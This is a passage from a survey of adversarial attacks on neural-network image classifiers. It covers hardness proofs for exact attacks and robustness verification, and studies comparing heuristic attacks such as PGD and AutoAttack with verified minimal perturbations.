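Model inversion is also harder to check than evasion. An evasion attacker can check a guess by running the target model, but in model inversion somebody has to judge whether a reconstructed face is recognisable. Smith and colleagues scored the same images with two classifiers, the usual one and an adversarially trained one. For one adversarially trained target model, the usual classifier recognised 43.0 percent of the reconstructions and the adversarially trained classifier recognised 90.1 percent. For the undefended model, the figures were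 82.3 percent and 46.3 percent respectively. A low score can therefore come from a weak search or from an unsuitable scoring classifier.

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that deliberately misleads attackers who can only query the model. It leaves the classifier and its top label unchanged but alters the probabilities so that an attacker who estimates a slope from them searches in the wrong direction. On CIFAR-10, with at most 1,000 queries per image, the defence reduced the success rate of Square Attack under the ℓ∞ norm from 99.4 to 30.7 percent.

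They also tried two adaptive attacks on a network for larger photographs. The first averages ten outputs for each query, which helps against random defences but not against this one, which returns the same output every time. It succeeded on 24.0 percent of images. The second reverses direction when progress stalls, and it succeeded on 30.1 percent. Ordinary Square Attack had reached 33.8 percent on the same network under the ℓ∞ norm, though this is only a rough comparison if the adaptive runs used another norm. Both adaptive attacks were designed for earlier defences, and neither includes a step to undo the distortion that this defence adds.

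The defence can still be useful to a company that limits queries, because it makes one efficient kind of attack, which uses the model's probabilities, harder. But it leaves the top label unchanged, so it does nothing to stop attacks that use only labels, though these usually need more queries.

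## 2017 to 2023: proofs that the exact problem is hard

In 2010 Nelson and colleagues expected that nobody would find a general method for near-optimal attacks on classifiers with many local minima. Neural networks generally have many local minima. From 2017 on, researchers proved that no exact attack can be fast on every network unless P equals NP. The proofs are about networks that use the ReLU, the function from the toy model that leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into 0.

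Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that, given limits on the inputs and outputs of a ReLU network, deciding whether any permitted input leads to a permitted output is NP-complete. For example, an engineer might want to know whether a network that helps pilots avoid collisions ever advises a turn when the other aircraft is far away. The attacker's question is a special case of this problem. Special cases of hard problems are sometimes easy, but Marro and Lombardi showed in 2023 that deciding whether an adversarial example exists within ε is also NP-complete. Their theorem covers targeted and untargeted attacks and the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, among others.

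### A network that evaluates a formula

Both proofs start from 3SAT, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be true. The formula is a list of clauses. Each clause joins three variables, or their negations, with "or", and all the clauses must hold at once. Here is a formula with two clauses:

(A or B or C) and (not A or not B or C)

Setting A to true and B and C to false satisfies the formula. Setting A and B to true and C to false does not, because the clause "not A or not B or C" is then false. Three variables have only eight possible assignments, but each additional variable doubles that number, and no known method is fast for all formulas.

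A ReLU network can evaluate such a formula if 1 stands for true and 0 for false. It needs three kinds of gate.

- NOT a is 1 − a.
- a OR b OR c is 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c). If all three inputs are 0, this gives 1 − 1 = 0. If at least one is 1, the ReLU receives zero or less, and the gate gives exactly 1 however many of the others are also 1.
- The AND of m clauses is ReLU(sum − (m − 1)). With two clauses, the result is 1 if both are 1 and 0 otherwise.

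The NOT and OR gates come from Katz and colleagues. The AND gate is the one that Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, use for a related proof. (Marro and Lombardi print an OR gate that wrongly gives 1 when both its inputs are 0, but the gate above repairs the slip and their theorem stands.)

For the example, the network computes:

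y₁ = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

y₂ = 1 − ReLU(1 − (1 − a) − (1 − b) − c)

output = ReLU(y₁ + y₂ − 1)

| a, b, c | y₁ | y₂ | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

### Holding the inputs to 0 or 1

The gates work only for inputs of exactly 0 or 1, but a pixel can have any brightness in between. For example, the formula (A or A or A) and (not A or not A or not A) can never be true. Yet when the input for A is 0.5, each OR gate receives a total of 1.5 and outputs 1, so the network also outputs 1, as if the formula were satisfied.

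Katz and colleagues tried to exclude such inputs with an extra gate whose output had to stay within a small range. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, showed that this gate lets every input between 0 and 1 through. They replaced it with

ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½

which is 0 only if x is 0 or 1. At x = 0.3, for example, it gives 0.2 + 0 − 0.5 = −0.3. Requiring this output to be 0 leaves only the inputs that the gates can handle.

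Sälzer and Lange also filled a gap in the argument that the problem belongs to NP. Each "yes" answer needs a short proof, and Katz and colleagues had not shown that a suitable input can always be written with few enough digits. Sälzer and Lange's proof starts from a list of which ReLUs pass their value on and which give 0. With this list fixed, the network is linear, and a computer can find a suitable input in polynomial time. The 2017 theorem therefore holds despite the errors in its original proof.

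An attacker can't require an internal gate to give 0, because the success of an attack depends only on the label. Marro and Lombardi therefore make the network round its own inputs, so that values up to ½ count as 0 and larger ones as 1. They assume that inputs have a fixed precision, as digital images do. If brightness comes in steps of 0.01, two ReLUs are enough to round a pixel:

100 · (ReLU(x − 0.5) − ReLU(x − 0.51))

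This is 0 for every x up to 0.5 and 1 for every x from 0.51 upwards, and no pixel can have a value in between.

In the attack problem, every pixel of the original input is ½ and the budget is ½ under the ℓ∞ norm, so the attacker can reach every possible image. The network rounds the pixels, evaluates the formula, and outputs the label 1 if the formula is true and 0 if it is false. An extra gate ensures that the original input gets the label 0.

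If some assignment satisfies the formula, the attacker can set each pixel to the value of its variable, 0 or 1, and the label changes to 1. Conversely, if any image gets the label 1, rounding its pixels gives an assignment that satisfies the formula. In the two-clause example, the image (0.9, 0.2, 0.3) is adversarial because it rounds to (1, 0, 0), which satisfies the formula. If no assignment satisfies the formula, no adversarial example exists. A fast exact attack would therefore solve 3SAT quickly, and with it every other problem in NP.

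The proof doesn't depend on a budget of ½, which is far larger than any that researchers use for photographs. The same argument works with a budget of 0.01, because the network rounds at ½ and raising a pixel by a single step of 0.01 is enough to turn "false" into "true".

### Proving robustness, and training for it

The defender asks whether no adversarial example exists within ε. The answer is always the opposite of the answer to the attacker's question, so the defender's question is coNP-complete. If every robust network had a short proof of robustness that a computer could check quickly, NP would equal coNP, which most computer scientists doubt.

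Training a robust network is harder still, at least in the worst case. Marro and Lombardi study the problem of finding parameters such that the label stays the same for all inputs within ε of a given one. They prove it complete for Σ₂ᵖ, the class of questions of the form "does some p exist such that, for all q, an easily checked condition holds?" No efficient way to solve such a problem is known, even if every NP question could be answered instantly. Any one set of parameters could then be tested in a single step, but there may be exponentially many sets to test.

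The proof divides the variables of a formula between the defender and the attacker, who succeeds if the formula is true. Take (A or B) and (A or not B), where the defender sets A through the parameters and the attacker sets B through the input. If the defender makes A false, the attacker would need B to be both true and false, so no adversarial example exists. If the defender makes A true, every changed input is adversarial. Finding the safe choice is trivial here, but with many variables on each side it is Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

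Marro and Lombardi offer this asymmetry as a reason why attackers keep breaking defences, but it is a weak explanation for the cases known so far. The theorem has to restrict the allowed parameters, because otherwise a defender could set every weight to zero and get a network that is robust but useless, since it always gives the same label. The proof allows only parameters of 0 or 1 that are substituted into a formula, which is very unlike ordinary training. Many of the defences that Athalye and colleagues broke had failed for a simpler reason, since their designers had tested them with attacks that the defences disrupted.

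The asymmetry can also favour the defender. Marro and Lombardi describe a defence called Counter-Attack, which runs an exact attack on every input and raises an alarm if it finds another input within ε that has a different label. If an attacker changes x into x′ within that distance and the label changes, the alarm goes off because x is close to x′ and has a different label. An attacker with a larger budget must find a misclassified input with no differently labelled input within ε. This is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, while running the defence is NP-hard. But the defender has to solve that NP-hard problem for every input, and unaltered inputs near a decision boundary also set off the alarm.

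Other security questions have the same "exists, for all" form. A backdoor is a flaw planted during training that makes a model misbehave on inputs containing a certain pattern, the trigger. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) proves that detecting a trigger in a ReLU network is Σ₂ᵖ-complete if the trigger's values come from a fixed, finite set. Under the usual assumptions about these complexity classes, no scanner can replace the search for triggers with a polynomial number of robustness checks. The paper also considers networks with uncertain parameters, for instance because memory faults may shift each stored weight slightly. Checking such a network is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, even if the network contains no ReLUs.

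### Why an approximate answer is hard too

Lowd and Meek had avoided hard exact problems by accepting any attack within a factor of k of the best one. Weng and colleagues showed in 2018 that for ReLU networks in general, approximation is also hard, at least when the change is measured in the ℓ1 norm. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee an estimate of the smallest change within a factor of 0.99 ln n, where n is the number of neurons. For 10,000 neurons this factor would be about 9, but the result is asymptotic, so this number is only a rough guide to the scale.

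The proof uses set cover, which can be pictured as a hiring problem in which a company needs people who between them speak n languages and wants to hire as few as possible. Each candidate becomes one input of the network, set to 1 if hired and 0 if not. Each language becomes an OR gate over the candidates who speak it, and an AND gate combines the OR gates. The original input is all zeros. The label changes once the team covers every language, and the ℓ1 size of the change to the input is the number of people hired, so the smallest adversarial change corresponds to the smallest team. Earlier work had shown that, unless P equals NP, no fast algorithm can always find a team within a factor of about ln n of the smallest.

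This version allows only inputs of 0 and 1. For inputs in between, Weng and colleagues add gates that count a candidate as hired only if the input is close to 1. These gates give the network more neurons than there are languages, so the printed constant of 0.99 is probably too high. The factor still grows with the logarithm of the network's size, which rules out any fixed k.

The result limits attackers and verifiers equally, because multiplying a lower bound that is within a factor of k of the minimum by k gives an upper bound that is also within a factor of k.

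### Models that are easy to attack exactly

The exact problem is easy for sufficiently simple models, such as a linear classifier with score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b. If inputs have no upper or lower limits, the smallest ℓ∞ change that reaches the boundary is the absolute value of the score divided by the sum of the absolute values of the weights. With weights 3 and −1 and a score of 0.8, the change is 0.8/4 = 0.2. The attacker lowers x₁ by 0.2, which reduces the score by 0.6, and raises x₂ by 0.2, which reduces it by the remaining 0.2.

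A degree-2 polynomial threshold function extends a linear classifier by allowing squares and products such as x₁x₂ in its score, so the best change to one input can depend on what the attacker does to another. *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* (Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan, 2019) gives a polynomial-time method for these functions that needs some slack in the budget ε. It either finds an adversarial example within γε or proves that none exists within ε, for some factor γ of at least 1. With γ = 2 and ε = 0.1, a nearest error at distance 0.15 could lead to either result. For linear classifiers γ is 1, so the method is exact. For learning a robust degree-2 function, Awasthi and colleagues achieve a factor that grows at most like √(log n) with the number of inputs n, and they prove that learning one without any slack is computationally hard. Marro and Lombardi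 cite the method as one that either proves robustness or finds an adversarial example, and do not mention the slack.

Combining several linear classifiers can make the exact problem hard again. *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (Perdomo and Singer, 2019) studies a defender who answers each query with a classifier picked at random from a set. With five two-class linear classifiers, there are at most 2⁵ = 32 combinations of answers, and the inputs that produce any one combination form a convex region. The attacker can check which regions are reachable within the budget and choose the most damaging one, which takes polynomial time for any fixed number of classifiers. With 50 classifiers there could be about 10¹⁵ combinations, and Perdomo and Singer prove that the problem is NP-hard when the number of classifiers grows with the number of inputs.

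They also prove that gradient search works despite this when the defence is weakest, meaning that a single change within the budget fools all the classifiers at once. In that case, gradient descent on a suitable loss comes as close to an optimal attack as the attacker wants. The loss adds up how far the input still is on the correct side of each boundary, which makes it convex, so the search can't get stuck.

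Sälzer and Lange's argument implies that the question can also be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, because a computer can check every combination of active and inactive ReLUs. This is of little direct use for a network with 300 ReLUs, which has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations.

### Hardness from cryptography

NP-completeness implies only that some networks are hard to attack. A defender who relies on hardness needs attacks to fail nearly every time, which is the kind of hardness cryptographers look for. Marro and Lombardi describe a 2020 construction by Garg and colleagues in which each input must carry a valid digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can compute but anyone can check. An attacker who changes the input has to forge a new signature, which is infeasible in polynomial time under standard assumptions.

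Such a model could resist every practical attack without being robust against an attacker with unlimited time. But it needs a trusted party to sign the inputs. It would not protect a car from stickers on a stop sign, because the stickers are already there when the camera takes and signs the picture.

Cryptography also limits what a defender can do. Awasthi and colleagues cite a learning task, designed by Bubeck and colleagues, in which a modest number of examples contains enough information to find a robust classifier, but under cryptographic assumptions no polynomial-time method can find one. According to Wurm, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect. Wurm distinguishes this from the Σ₂ᵖ result because it concerns one specially planted kind of backdoor and rests on cryptographic assumptions. The Σ₂ᵖ result covers all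 ReLU networks together, and many of them may be easy to check.

### From the worst case to trained networks

The network in Marro and Lombardi's proof rounds its inputs, so its output is flat almost everywhere and jumps at ½. An attacker who followed the gradient would learn almost nothing. Networks trained on photographs usually have gradients that an attacker can follow, as attacks since 2013 had shown. Marro and Lombardi acknowledge that they chose their networks "without considering how likely they are to arise in natural settings". They point out that real networks can learn functions as complex as logical formulas, but this doesn't show that training on images tends to produce the hard ones.

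One might hope that the difficulty depends on some unusual feature of the design, such as great depth or carefully chosen weights. Sälzer and Lange showed that the general question stays NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and, in deeper networks, when all weights and biases come from just three values, one negative, one positive and zero. More recent results point the same way:

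- *Additive Models Explained* (2025) proves that verification is NP-hard even for networks with a single input and a single output. The toy model also has one input, but its two ReLUs sit in one layer, so its score has only three straight pieces and anyone can check them all. In a deep network, the number of pieces can double with each layer.
- *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves hardness for networks whose layers are only four neurons wide, even if the verifier may ignore violations smaller than a fixed tolerance.
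- Goyal and Dutta (2026), in *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, prove a verification problem NP-complete for networks whose internal values can take only two values.

Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, showed mathematically that exact verification stays hard when independent random noise is added to every weight and bias. The noise had a standard deviation of about 0.0005, for weights between −1 and 1. No exact verifier can run in polynomial time on average over this noise for every starting network, unless a randomized algorithm can solve every NP problem in polynomial time with a small chance of error. The result addresses the objection that hard networks might depend on exact coincidences among the weights, which the small noise always present in real weights would destroy.

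The proof starts from formulas in which either all clauses can hold at once or at least a tenth of them fail under every assignment. Telling the two kinds apart is also NP-hard. Soltanalian builds a network whose highest possible output is a third of the largest number of clauses that can hold at once. For 600 clauses, this output is 200 if the formula is satisfiable and at most 180 if it is not, so a threshold of 190 leaves a margin of 10 on each side. The noise affects more than 8,000 weights and biases, but the probability that it moves the highest output across the threshold is below e⁻⁷⁵, so the difficulty of finding that output does not depend on exact weights.

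The theorem answers the objection about coincidences, but not the one about artificial networks, because somebody still designs the network around a formula before adding a small amount of noise. Soltanalian writes that the theorem "does not claim that typical trained networks are usually hard". None of the other results from 2025 and 2026 described here shows that they are. A proof about typical networks would need assumptions about the training data and the learning algorithm, and Marro and Lombardi note that such average-case proofs remain very difficult except in special cases.

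Verification programs also show that the worst case is a poor guide to how hard a particular network is to verify. Katz and colleagues proved properties of real collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, because their program could ignore many of the ReLUs and didn't have to try every combination of active and inactive ones. Weng and colleagues, who proved that no fast method can guarantee a good estimate, also wrote fast programs whose lower bounds came within a factor of two to three of the exact minimum on small networks. However, networks with more than a few million neurons are still a challenge for verifiers, according to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025).

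Where the hardness matters, it restricts someone trying to prove robustness more than it restricts an attacker. Unless P equals NP, every fast attack misses some adversarial examples. Suppose an attack fails on 10 of 100 vulnerable images. The attacker still succeeds on 90 and needs only one, but someone using the attack to certify the model would wrongly count the other 10 as robust.

The theorems don't account for the defender's freedom to choose the network. Soltanalian's result doesn't rule out fast exact verification of special designs, such as networks in which only a few ReLUs can switch between active and inactive within the budget. For networks that weren't designed to make the problem easy or hard, complexity theory doesn't determine how far a heuristic attack falls short of the exact one. Marro and Lombardi ran experiments on small trained networks to measure this gap.

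## 2017 to 2026: measuring how far heuristic attacks fall short

To measure how far a heuristic attack falls short on a trained network, researchers need to know the smallest change that would fool the network. On small networks they can find it with a complete verifier, a program that, given enough time, either finds an adversarial example within a stated budget or proves that none exists. These programs seldom finish on large networks, so researchers there compare attacks with substitutes for the true answer.

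### How a verifier finds the smallest change

The toy model from the first section is small enough to verify by hand. Its score is

s(x) = 1 − 2·ReLU(x + 0.1) − 10·ReLU(−x − 0.2)

and the model is right while the score is positive. The input is x = 0, and the question is whether any error lies within 0.25 of it. A quick test looks at each ReLU separately. Within this budget, the first gives at most 0.35 and the second at most 0.05, so the score is at least 1 − 0.7 − 0.5 = −0.2. A negative bound settles nothing. It is too pessimistic because the first ReLU reaches its maximum at x = 0.25 and the second at x = −0.25, and no input is in both places.

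The verifier then splits the problem into two cases. If the second ReLU is inactive, x is at least −0.2 and the score is at least 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. If it is active, x lies between −0.25 and −0.2, the first ReLU gives 0, and the score is at least 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Both bounds are positive, so no error exists within 0.25. With a budget of 0.35, the bound in the second case falls to −0.5, and the input x = −0.35 actually has that score, so the verifier has found an error. A network with many ReLUs can require an enormous number of cases, and verifiers differ mainly in how tight their bounds are and which ReLU they split first.

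Binary search turns these yes-or-no answers into a distance. The slope attack found an error at 0.4, so the smallest change that causes an error lies between 0 and 0.4. The verifier proves that there is no error within 0.2, then finds one within 0.3, then proves that there is none within 0.25. Each answer halves the remaining range, and nine answers locate the smallest change to within 0.001.

The true minimum is 0.3, so the attack's change of 0.4 is a third larger than the minimum. Some papers report this percentage, and others report how much smaller the minimum is than the attack's change, which here is a quarter.

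### Ten digits and nine wrong labels

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, applied this method to Carlini and Wagner's attack. They trained a network with about 20,000 weights and fewer than 100 hidden neurons, which classified 97 percent of MNIST digits correctly, and a second version trained against PGD. They ran the attack on ten images for each of the nine wrong labels, giving 90 cases for each network and norm. They then searched for a smaller change with Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues had tried on collision-avoidance networks. The table covers the cases the verifier finished.

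| Network and norm | Cases finished, of 90 | Average change, attack | Average smallest change | Average reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, ℓ∞ | 38 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary, ℓ1 | 6 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Trained against PGD, ℓ∞ | 81 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Trained against PGD, ℓ1 | 64 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

The last column averages the percentages from individual cases, so it can't be calculated from the two columns before it. Carlini and colleagues disregarded the second row because six cases are too few. In the other rows, the true smallest change was on average 6 to 12 percent smaller than the one the attack found.

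The cases the verifier finished were not a random sample. In every row of the table, the attack's average change was smaller in the finished cases than in all 90. For the ordinary network under the ℓ1 norm, it was 1.94 in the finished cases and 7.55 overall. The table's results therefore apply mainly to images that the network misclassifies after a small change.

Some misses were much larger than the averages. In many cases the smallest change was 30 or 40 percent smaller than the attack's, so the attack's change was about 1.4 to 1.7 times as large as necessary. The misses came in clusters. For an image of a 9 on the PGD-trained network, the true minimum was between 21 and 47 percent smaller than the attack's change, depending on the target label. When Carlini and colleagues examined the worst clusters, they found that gradient descent had initially moved away from the nearest error for most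 of the labels, as it does in the toy model.

They then tried restarting the attack from different points. When it started a small step from the original image toward the true nearest error, gradient descent found that error. Small steps in random directions did not help much. So a gradient attack could reach the better solution, but only from starting points that random restarts rarely hit. Mądry and colleagues' experiment with 100,000 restarts could not rule out this possibility, which occurred here on a network with fewer than 100 hidden neurons.

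The results support only the claim that a good gradient attack usually comes close to the minimum distortion on a small network. Carlini and colleagues read their averages as support for a stronger claim, that gradient attacks are "universal".

The verifier's results give firmer support to training against PGD. On the 35 cases that the verifier finished for both networks under the ℓ∞ norm, the average smallest change needed to cause an error rose from 0.039 to 0.165 after the training. This comparison does not depend on any attack, so the training had really moved the errors further away on average. In 7 of the 35 cases, however, the nearest error was closer after the training, by 12.8 percent on average.

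### Handing the cases to a general solver

Reluplex was slow, and later work replaced it with general-purpose optimisation software. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake showed how in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2019). Suppose that simple bounds show that the input z of a ReLU lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. Its output r then satisfies

r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, r ≤ u·a, r ≤ z − l·(1 − a), with a either 0 or 1

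These conditions force r to equal z when a is 1 and 0 when a is 0. A mixed-integer solver can solve this kind of problem, in which some variables must be whole numbers and everything else is linear. It can minimise the size of the change without a separate binary search.

For one MNIST classifier and perturbations of ℓ∞ norm at most 0.1, Tjeng and colleagues found adversarial examples for 4.38 percent of the test images and proved that none exist for the rest. Across the networks they studied, their solver found more adversarial examples than a strong gradient attack did.

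### UG100

Marro and Lombardi used this solver, MIPVerify, for the largest comparison of heuristic attacks with the true minimum described here. They took about 2,300 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each dataset, they trained three small network designs in three ways, giving nine networks with 2,000 to 80,000 parameters. They ran six attacks on every image, including PGD, DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's, and also tried random noise. They kept the smallest successful ℓ∞ change that any of these found, then ran the solver to find the true minimum. The project took about 45,000 core-hours, or roughly five years on a single processor core. They published the results as the UG100 dataset, which covers 2,241 MNIST and 2,269 CIFAR-10 images.

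The pooled attacks came close, with an average distance 4.09 percent above the true average on MNIST and 2.21 percent above it on CIFAR-10. The excess was less than one of the 255 brightness steps in about 80 percent of the MNIST cases and 98 percent of the CIFAR-10 cases.

An error of this size seldom changes the result of a fixed-budget test, because few budgets fall between the true distance and the distance the attack found.

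The gap is smaller than the one Carlini and colleagues found, probably in part because of the study's design. Marro and Lombardi used a pool of attacks, so others could make up for one that failed. They also accepted any wrong label, so a poor search for one label mattered less if another label was nearer.

Extra computation hardly reduced the excess. With faster settings, the attacks took about eight hours on one desktop computer, and the excess was 4.65 percent on MNIST and 2.04 percent on CIFAR-10. This suggests that the remaining gap came from searches that had converged to the wrong point. The choice of attacks mattered more than their number. Leaving out the fast gradient sign method and the random noise made almost no difference to how well the pool predicted the true distance.

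Marro and Lombardi wanted to predict the true distance from the attack's distance because a defender could correct for a consistent error. If an attack always overestimated the distance by 10 percent, dividing its result by 1.1 would give the exact distance. They fitted a straight line between the two distances, and on average it explained 99.2 percent of the variation on MNIST and 99.7 percent on CIFAR-10. The corrected distance is a good estimate for these networks, but not a guarantee for any single image. The line also does not apply to a network whose defence disrupts the attacks, because the attack's distance could grow while the true distance stayed the same. Marro and Lombardi say that their results may not hold for other data or other defended models.

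### The cases left out

The UG100 averages exclude the cases in which the solver could not prove that it had found the minimum, which were 11.95 percent of cases for MNIST and 16.30 percent for CIFAR-10. Marro and Lombardi had also removed any image on which the solver crashed for at least one network.

Nobody knows how well the attacks did on the excluded cases. These cases were hard for the solver, and whatever makes an image hard for a solver may also make it hard for an attack. If the attacks overestimated the distance by 30 percent in the excluded MNIST cases, the overall overestimate would be about 7 percent instead of 4.

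The networks were also inaccurate by the standards of the field. With ordinary training, they classified only 48 to 56 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly, because they had to be small enough for a solver to handle. The measurement is therefore most reliable for small, inaccurate networks that few people would use.

### A larger gap with AutoAttack

In *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities*, Wu, Zeljić and colleagues (2022) found much larger gaps on somewhat bigger networks. Their verifier first relaxes the problem by letting the variable a in the mixed-integer formulation take any value between 0 and 1. The relaxed problem is easy to solve, but it allows outputs that no real ReLU would give. For example, if a ReLU's input can range from −1 to 1, the relaxation allows any output between 0 and 0.5 for an input of 0, although the correct output is 0.

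The verifier measures how badly a solution violates the real network by adding up the errors of all the ReLUs. The error of one ReLU is

E = min(r − z, r)

which is 0 exactly when r is the correct output. If the sum reaches 0, the solution describes a real adversarial example. To lower the sum, the verifier guesses which ReLUs are active, solves the easy problem for that guess, then flips one ReLU at random and tries again. It always accepts a flip that lowers the sum and sometimes accepts one that raises it, which lets it escape from local optima. This inner search has no practical guarantee of success, so Wu and colleagues place it inside an exhaustive search over cases. Their exact method thus relies on a heuristic for much of its speed.

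The best version settled 730 of 990 verification questions, with an hour allowed for each. A mixed-integer solver using Tjeng and colleagues' formulation settled 673, and the same exhaustive search without the new method settled 463.

Wu and colleagues then used the verifier to improve on AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks. They tested 40 correctly classified digits on each of three MNIST networks with between 512 and 1,536 ReLUs, for a total of 120 cases. In each case they started from the smallest change AutoAttack had found and lowered the limit on the change's size by 2 percent at a time, until the verifier proved that no smaller change would work or 30 minutes had passed. They found a smaller change in 53.3 percent of the cases. The average reduction was 26.3 percent and the largest was 58 percent, so in the worst case AutoAttack's change was more than twice as large as necessary.

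The reduction averages about 14 percent over all 120 cases. The true gap may be larger because the verifier searched only for inputs with the same wrong label that AutoAttack had reached, and some searches may have run out of time before reaching the minimum.

The figures of 4 and 14 percent come from different attacks on different networks. AutoAttack consists mostly of attacks that try to cause an error within a fixed perturbation budget, while several of the attacks in UG100 look for the smallest change that causes one. The networks were also larger here. Without a study that varies one factor at a time, nobody can tell which difference mattered most, so the 4 percent figure can't be taken as a general property of heuristic attacks.

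### A sensible guess that can be far off

A 1-nearest-neighbour classifier stores its training examples and gives each new input the label of the closest one. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*, showed that the smallest adversarial change does not always lie on a straight line from the input to a training example with another label. Earlier researchers had believed that it did. Searching only along these lines can overestimate the smallest change by any factor.

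Suppose each input has two numbers. The stored example A = (0, 1) has the correct label and B = (0, −1) has the wrong one, so the classifier gives the wrong label whenever the second number is negative. The input (10, 0.1) reaches the boundary if its second number falls by 0.1. If it moves in a straight line toward B, it reaches the boundary after about 0.91, which is nine times as far. For the input (100, 0.1), the distance along the line is about 91 times the shortest distance, and the ratio keeps growing as the first number increases.

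The exact answer can be computed efficiently here. For each stored example with a wrong label, Wang and colleagues look for the smallest change that brings the input at least as close to that example as to every example with the correct label. Each comparison gives a linear condition on the change, so the problem is convex and can be solved in polynomial time. The smallest of these changes is the true minimum. An attacker who stops early still has a valid attack, which gives an upper bound on the minimum. A defender can work on a companion problem, called the dual, in which any permitted solution helps to prove a lower bound. If both finish their calculations, the two bounds are equal.

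This efficient method does not extend to classifiers that take a vote among several neighbours, because the number of conditions grows exponentially with the number of neighbours. For these classifiers, Wang and colleagues compute only upper and lower bounds.

### Bounds from below for larger networks

Complete verifiers are too slow to finish on most neural networks in use, but they can still give a certified bound, a distance within which they have proved that no adversarial example exists. An attack gives a distance at which one does exist, so the true minimum lies between these two distances.

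Certified bounds usually come from the same relaxation that Wu and colleagues start from. The relaxed network allows every output the real one can produce, plus others, so if it makes no error within a given distance of an input, the real network makes none either. But each relaxed ReLU adds slack that later layers can amplify, so the relaxed version of a deep network may allow errors very close to the input even when the real network is robust.

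The gap between proven and measured robustness depends heavily on how the network was trained. For the one RobustBench entry with a proven lower bound on robust accuracy, the bound is only 0.4 percentage points below the accuracy under attack. The best entry in the same ranking has more than twice the accuracy under attack but no proven lower bound, so its true robust accuracy might be much lower than measured.

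The networks used in verification competitions give an idea of the size verifiers can handle. Wu and colleagues took some of their test networks from a 2021 competition. The MNIST networks had up to 1,536 ReLUs and the CIFAR-10 networks up to 5,196. The best version of their verifier settled 136 of 270 questions about the MNIST networks and 166 of 270 about the CIFAR-10 networks, with a limit of one hour per question on one processor thread. Verifiers that use graphics processors can handle larger networks, but not the largest ones.

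In 2018, Weng and several colleagues tried to avoid this limit with CLEVER, a score that estimates a lower bound on the distance to the nearest error instead of proving one. If the correct label leads by a margin m, and the lead cannot change faster than K per unit of distance, then no error lies closer than m/K. K is hard to compute for a large network, so CLEVER measures the slope of the lead at many random points near the input. It then uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to estimate the steepest slope in the region from the steepest ones in the sample.

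In the toy model, the margin is 0.8 and the steepest slope within 0.35 is 10, so the bound is 0.08. This is valid but far below the true distance of 0.3. If every sampled point misses the steep stretch below −0.2, the steepest slope in the sample is 2. The same calculation then gives 0.4, which is more than the true distance and so not a valid bound. Such a miss is unlikely when the input is a single number, but a steep stretch can be much harder to sample when the input has hundreds of pixels.

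Goodfellow pointed out the same year that gradient masking makes CLEVER overestimate the distance, because the sampled slopes can all be zero while the errors remain. CLEVER therefore fails on the same defences as gradient attacks, and its estimated lower bound is not a guarantee because it can be higher than the true distance.

### Comparing an attack with the best of a pool

The other substitute for the true minimum is the best result of many attacks. Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2022), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, took apart eight known attacks and recombined their components, such as the loss function, the optimiser and the use of random restarts. This produced 576 attacks, of which 568 were new. They compared each one with a hypothetical attack that uses whichever of the 576 does best at a given budget:

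accuracy under the ensemble at budget b = lowest accuracy that any single attack reaches within b

Each attack is compared with an ensemble called the Pareto Ensemble Attack. The smaller the area between their accuracy curves, the better the attack. Across seven datasets, including network traffic and malware as well as images, no single attack was best at every budget. Which attacks did well depended on the data, the norm and whether the model had been trained against PGD.

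The well-known attacks were often not the best. Sheatsley and colleagues measured the budget each attack needed to push accuracy on MNIST below 1 percent. The best new ℓ2 attack needed half as much as Carlini and Wagner's, and the best ℓ0 attack needed 41 percent less than the saliency-map attack. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the best attack needed a budget of 0.22, compared with 0.29 for PGD. The new attacks also follow gradients, so the result gives some reason to doubt the description of PGD as a universal first-order attack.

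Sheatsley and colleagues acknowledge that the 1 percent threshold is a crude measure. DeepFool lowered accuracy very quickly with tiny changes, but it counts as a complete failure by this measure because it never got accuracy below 1 percent. The researchers therefore prefer the area between the curves.

Cinà and colleagues use a stricter reference in AttackBench. They pick the best attack for each image separately, which gives a lower curve whenever different attacks succeed on different images. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, build on this reference and call it the attack frontier. Let d_a(x) be the smallest successful change that attack a finds for image x. The frontier uses

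d*(x) = smallest d_a(x) over all attacks a in the pool

Here d* is the best change anyone in the pool has found, and it may be larger than the true minimum. To score an attack, they draw its robust accuracy as a curve that falls as the budget grows. Let A be the area under this curve and A* the area under the frontier, both up to the budget ε₀ at which the frontier reaches zero. With ρ₀ for the accuracy on unaltered images, the score is

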